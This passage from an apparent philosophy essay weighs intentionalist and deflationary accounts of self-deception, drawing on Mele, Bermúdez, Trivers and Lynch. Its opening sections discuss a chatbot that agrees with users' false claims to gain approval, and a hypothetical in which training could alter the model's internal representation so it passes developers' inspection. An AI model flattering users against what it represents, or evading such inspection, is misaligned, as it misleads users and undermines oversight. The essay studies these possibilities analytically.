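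For the model to end up deceived in the ordinary sense, training would have to change its internal representation, not only its answer. The model would have to treat Sydney as the capital even when nobody had expressed an opinion, and in tasks that depend on the fact, such as planning a visit to the Australian parliament. Its internal signal that the claim is false would have to disappear or stop affecting its answers. The model would also need access to evidence that Canberra is the capital, because without it the model would only be misinformed.

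The Llama model in Chen and colleagues' study partly resembles a self-deceiver, because the user's opinion affected which answer it retrieved. But this happened within a conversation, and it was the user who misled the model.

Training could have a reason to change the representation itself. In the earlier example, agreement earned approval 80% of the time and correction 50%. Suppose developers now inspect the model's internal state and withdraw approval in half the cases where it agrees with a claim it represents as false. Agreement then earns approval only 40% of the time, so the model does better to correct the user. But if the model came to represent the claim as true, it would pass the inspection and agreement would earn approval 80% of the time again, so training could favour that change if it arose.

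Trivers makes the same proposal about people, with a suspicious listener in place of the inspection. Mele argues that if an unconscious belief in the truth produced the telltale signs of lying, the deceiver would be better off without it, and this applies here too. On Mele's view, evolution would therefore favour people who lost the true belief, and Trivers's proposal does not require people to hold two contradictory beliefs at once.

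A model that changed in this way would have a false belief because that belief led to reward. But this could happen without anyone intending it, in which case the intent clause would not be satisfied. A deflationist might also hesitate to call it self-deception, because Mele's conditions require that a person's *motives* bias how he treats the evidence, and a reward that once changed the model's weights isn't something the model wants.

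### Why the reason might be enough

The best argument for letting an unrepresented reason satisfy the intent clause starts from the question of why a desire biases belief in some cases and not in others, known as the selectivity problem. Some biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, affect people's thinking on any subject. But self-deception is selective, and Bermúdez thinks an intention to acquire the belief explains why.

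A free-floating rationale might also explain why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. Suppose that a comforting belief benefits a person by 2 units and that such beliefs are false 80% of the time. If the belief is about what a relative did last month, being wrong might do 1 unit of harm, so bias brings an average gain of 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If a hungry person hopes that a mushroom is edible, being wrong might do 100 units of harm, so bias brings an average loss of 0.8 × 100 − 2 = 78 units. People who were biased about their relatives but careful about mushrooms would do better than people who were biased about both. A father may want a mushroom to be edible as much as he wants his son to be innocent, yet he would deceive himself only about his son.

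These numbers are invented, and the explanation is true only if people with the other pattern of bias did worse because of it. But the explanation has an advantage with what Mele calls "twisted" self-deception, where people come to believe what they don't want to be true. A jealous husband may believe on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he dreads it. If overlooking a real affair used to do more harm than a false alarm, there was a reason for jealous people to be too suspicious. An intentionalist who relies on the husband's wishes would have to explain why he intends to acquire a belief that makes him miserable.

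The rationale also avoids the dynamic paradox. The father has no plan that he must hide from himself, so we don't have to divide his mind or suppose he forgot what he was doing. He might start to doubt his belief if he read about Trivers and recognised himself. But the rationale can explain his bias even if he doesn't know about the rationale.

An intentionalist could now argue that the clause only ever meant that self-deception has a purpose. Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel, who also commented on Mele's article, come close to this view. They hold that self-deception is defined by its function, which corresponds to the function of deceiving someone else. One of their examples is a well-known actress who hated Hollywood parties but needed to attend them for her career. She decided to act as if she were enjoying herself, and almost immediately came to believe that she was. Rachlin and Frankel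 think that deceiving oneself and deceiving others can both serve a person's long-term good.

Mele answers that similar functions wouldn't show that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. This seems right. A farmer may get up at five because he intended to or because a cockerel woke him. The cockerel would explain the time as well as an intention would, but it wouldn't show that he intended to get up then. Similarly, the rationale may explain why the father is biased about his son and not about mushrooms without being something he intends.

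### Whether intentions solve the selectivity problem

The case for the rationale also assumes that intentions would solve Bermúdez's problem if people had them, which Mele disputes. His example is Don, an academic who persuades himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Before submitting it, Don may have wanted just as strongly to believe that it was ready, with evidence at least as good, but he kept working on it for another week. If Don decided to deceive himself about the rejection but not about the article's readiness, something must explain the difference, and it might also explain the bias without an intention. For instance, Don may have been anxious not to submit an unfinished paper, but less worried about misjudging the referees.

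Mele later developed this answer with a psychological model in which people demand more evidence for a belief when being wrong would harm them more. Jurjako describes Mele's example of Gordon, a CIA agent accused of treason. Gordon's parents and colleagues have the same evidence and all want him to be innocent, but his parents conclude that he is innocent and his colleagues conclude that he is guilty. The colleagues could die if they trusted a traitor, whereas his parents would suffer most from wrongly believing him guilty.

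Bermúdez replies that the problem recurs, because a person deceives himself about only a few of the many things he would like to believe, even where being wrong would do him little harm and the evidence is unclear enough to allow the belief. Jurjako thinks nobody can meet the standard of explaining why he deceives himself about those few and not the rest. An intention to acquire a belief doesn't guarantee the belief, just as people can intend to become basketball players and fail. We would also have to explain why the person formed that intention in that situation.

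A free-floating rationale may explain why people in general are more often biased about their children than about mushrooms, but it doesn't explain why one father deceives himself when another, with the same evidence and an equally strong wish, does not. Bermúdez calls a version of this the revision problem. Two people hold the same belief and want it equally strongly to be true, but only one gives it up when contrary evidence appears. To explain the difference, we would need to know what happened in their lives and minds.

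### Purposes and intentions of other kinds

Mark Johnston (1988) explains self-deception by a process that serves a purpose without anyone intending it to. The father's anxiety that his son may be guilty leads him to believe that his son is innocent, and this belief makes him less anxious. Johnston calls such a process a *mental tropism*. A tropism is normally a movement such as a plant's growth towards light, which benefits the plant without being planned. On this view, it is no accident that the father's belief calms him, but he doesn't form it in order to calm himself.

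A mental tropism could have a free-floating rationale. It would exist because it reduces anxiety, or because less anxious people did better, without anyone representing that reason. But Johnston introduced it as an alternative to intention. He takes the same view of people who deceive themselves with a diary and a bad memory. They intend the forgetting to happen, but they do not forget intentionally. If he is right, even the clearest cases of planned self-deception depend at some point on a process that nobody directs.

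In *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, Lynch (2017) objects that such accounts portray self-deceivers as victims. His first example is the Irish businessman PJ Howard, whose partner, Sharon Collins, went to prison for hiring a man to kill him and his two sons. The evidence included detailed emails between Collins and the hired man, records of a money transfer, and traces of the poison ricin, but Howard still believed that someone had framed her. He defended her in court, visited her in prison and paid private investigators to look into her story. Lynch argues that people like Howard deceive themselves through intentional actions, without intending to deceive themselves.

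His evidence includes a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken. Women read an article that claimed a link between caffeine and a serious breast disease. It contained three reports for the link and one against it, and the researchers had put flaws in all four. Some of the women drank two to seven cups of coffee a day and others drank none. Judging by a memory test, the coffee drinkers paid as much attention to the threatening reports as to the reassuring one. But they listed significantly more weaknesses in the threatening reports than the other women did, and fewer in the reassuring report.

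Lynch concludes that the coffee drinkers intended to find flaws in the unwelcome evidence. The father could likewise be looking for reasons to doubt the neighbour. He wants to establish that his son is innocent, so in Lynch's terms he is concerned with the world, not with his own state of mind. This involves no paradox, because looking for flaws in evidence is respectable. The bias comes from what the father fails to do, such as asking about the watch, and that failure needn't be intentional.

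The experiment is less conclusive than Lynch suggests. The questionnaire asked all the women to list strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show that the coffee drinkers would have searched for flaws of their own accord. Perhaps they noticed flaws more easily in reports that worried them. Still, Lynch's account fits the father well. On this account, the father has real intentions that guide how he acquires his belief, but they don't satisfy the intent clause because they are about the neighbour's eyesight, not about what the father believes. If a conscious intention doesn't satisfy the clause when it is about the wrong thing, it is hard to see how a reason that nobody represents could.

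Lynch also answers the best remaining argument for intentions, which comes from Talbott. Talbott is impressed by how resourcefully self-deceivers resist the suggestion that they believe something only because they want to. They quote selectively, reinterpret contrary evidence, and intimidate those who disagree. Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, describes a similar pattern in Parker, an expert on Parkinson's disease who blames stress for his own tremors and stumbling. Parker avoids discussing his symptoms with his colleagues, and some critics of deflationary accounts consider this essential to his self-deception.

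A free-floating rationale can explain why people tend to protect comforting beliefs. It is less good at explaining how someone finds a new excuse for evidence he has never met before. That seems to involve an aim, but it could be the aim Lynch describes. A father who hopes to prove his son innocent may go on to question the neighbour's honesty if the neighbour turns out to have excellent eyesight. To show that his aim is to hold the belief, we would need a case where the two aims lead to different behaviour. Suppose a pill would make him believe in his son's innocence whatever the facts were. He would be tempted to take it if he mainly wanted the belief, but would have no use for it if he wanted to know that his son was innocent.

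### Which side an unrepresented reason supports

If a free-floating rationale can explain why the father's bias falls where it does, this favours deflationism. Bermúdez inferred an intention because he thought nothing else could explain selectivity, so another explanation weakens his inference. Intentionalists rightly insist that self-deception isn't just a random error, and the rationale also explains this without a hidden plan.

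The clause also loses some of its original support. Intentionalists often argue that deceiving oneself must be doing to oneself what one does when deceiving another. In his earlier paper, Lynch applies this reasoning to teaching. A teacher already knows what the pupil is learning, but a woman who teaches herself Italian doesn't already know Italian and learns it without a teacher. Similarly, "self-deceived" may not mean "deceived by oneself as a swindler deceives his victim".

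However, a rationale alone doesn't settle the dispute, because natural selection could have given people a tendency to form hidden intentions to deceive themselves. The rationale would then explain why people have the tendency, and the intentions would explain what happens in a particular case. An intentionalist could therefore accept everything Trivers says. Deflationists have to show that the bias works without such intentions, which requires evidence about how people treat information now. Mele's main evidence is of this kind and includes a study by Ziva Kunda in which women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced by a threatening article than women who consumed little, but no less convinced when the reported danger was modest.

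The chatbot also provides no direct support for deflationism, because its representation remained accurate and its answers therefore aren't examples of self-deception without an intention. They show at most that a reward can produce answers that systematically depart from what a system represents without anyone intending it. This makes it more plausible that something similar could happen in people, but we need evidence about people to show that it does.

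### Whether an intention could be a matter of degree

An intentionalist might reply that the conditions are too strict. Dennett thinks creatures appreciate their reasons to different degrees, and perhaps they also intend things to different degrees. The father, or even a chatbot, could then have enough of an intention to satisfy the clause.

Talbott counts an action as intentional if it is based on the agent's beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, even if none of this is conscious. Mele considers a much weaker notion. When Bob deliberately punches Al's arm, he ruptures some capillaries, though he isn't aiming to do this as an end or a means. In the ordinary, stronger sense, he doesn't rupture them intentionally. Mele thinks there is no legitimate weaker sense, but says that if there were, much ordinary self-deception might be intentional in that sense, and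 he could accept this without changing his view.

If Bob's kind of case is enough to satisfy the intent clause, the intentionalist wins, but the clause no longer separates intentionalism from its rival. Beth would then deceive herself intentionally because she intentionally looked at photographs. The clause would also stop separating self-deception from wishful thinking, which can result from intentional acts too. And it would do less to explain why we hold self-deceivers responsible. We blame people for side effects they should have foreseen, but we usually blame them more for what they set out to do.

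The intentionalist could set a higher threshold, requiring the father to be somewhat sensitive to threats to his belief and somewhat able to protect it by different means. This would be a reasonable test of whether he has an unconscious aim. But the more he keeps track of the aim and how to achieve it, the more he has to hide from himself, and the dynamic paradox begins to return. The intent clause can avoid the paradox by requiring very little, but it then loses its original force, and a rationale that nobody represents would meet only this weaker version.

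Degrees of intention wouldn't help with the object condition. A chatbot might be slightly sensitive to whether an answer will please a user, and a better model might be very sensitive to it, but neither would be any closer to aiming to change its own beliefs. If Lynch is right, the same is true of the father, who may be fully aware that he is looking for reasons to doubt the neighbour but hopes to change the case against his son rather than his own beliefs.
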